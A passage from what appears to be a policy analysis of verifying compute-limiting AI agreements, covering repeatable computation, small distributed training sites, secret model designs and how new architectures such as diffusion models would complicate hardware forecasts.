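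Parties worried about such theft could insist on exact repetition, which requires the verifier to copy the prover's hardware and software settings. DeepSeek's published software for its V4 models makes results repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed, so the extra cost may be small. But a verifier that had bought a different type of chip would have to replace its machines or emulate the prover's.

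The number of sites is also uncertain. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. A developer could split one large project into a thousand jobs that each look harmless. Harack and colleagues think random tests of small jobs would be enough to catch a major attempt, but the verifier would have to sample from many more sites than the 1,000 in the middle case.

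Secret designs cause a different problem, because the verifier has to order its machines before it knows how much memory the prover's model takes. A trusted cluster could eventually load the model and measure this without revealing the model to the verifier's staff, but the order has to be placed before then. The equipment for checking Soviet missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces took years to develop, and work on it began before the two sides signed.

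During a delay like that, developers may change how their models work. Mixture-of-experts designs meant that memory needs no longer rose in step with arithmetic, and Kimi K3's mix of linear and latent attention cut the cache per token to less than half that of its developer's previous model. A switch to diffusion models would be a bigger change, because the work per token would depend on how many times the model refines its draft, and the distinction between prefill and decode would mostly disappear. Forecasters would then need a new way to convert tokens per second into hardware, and nobody can measure that conversion until a diffusion model exists at the scale an agreement would cover.
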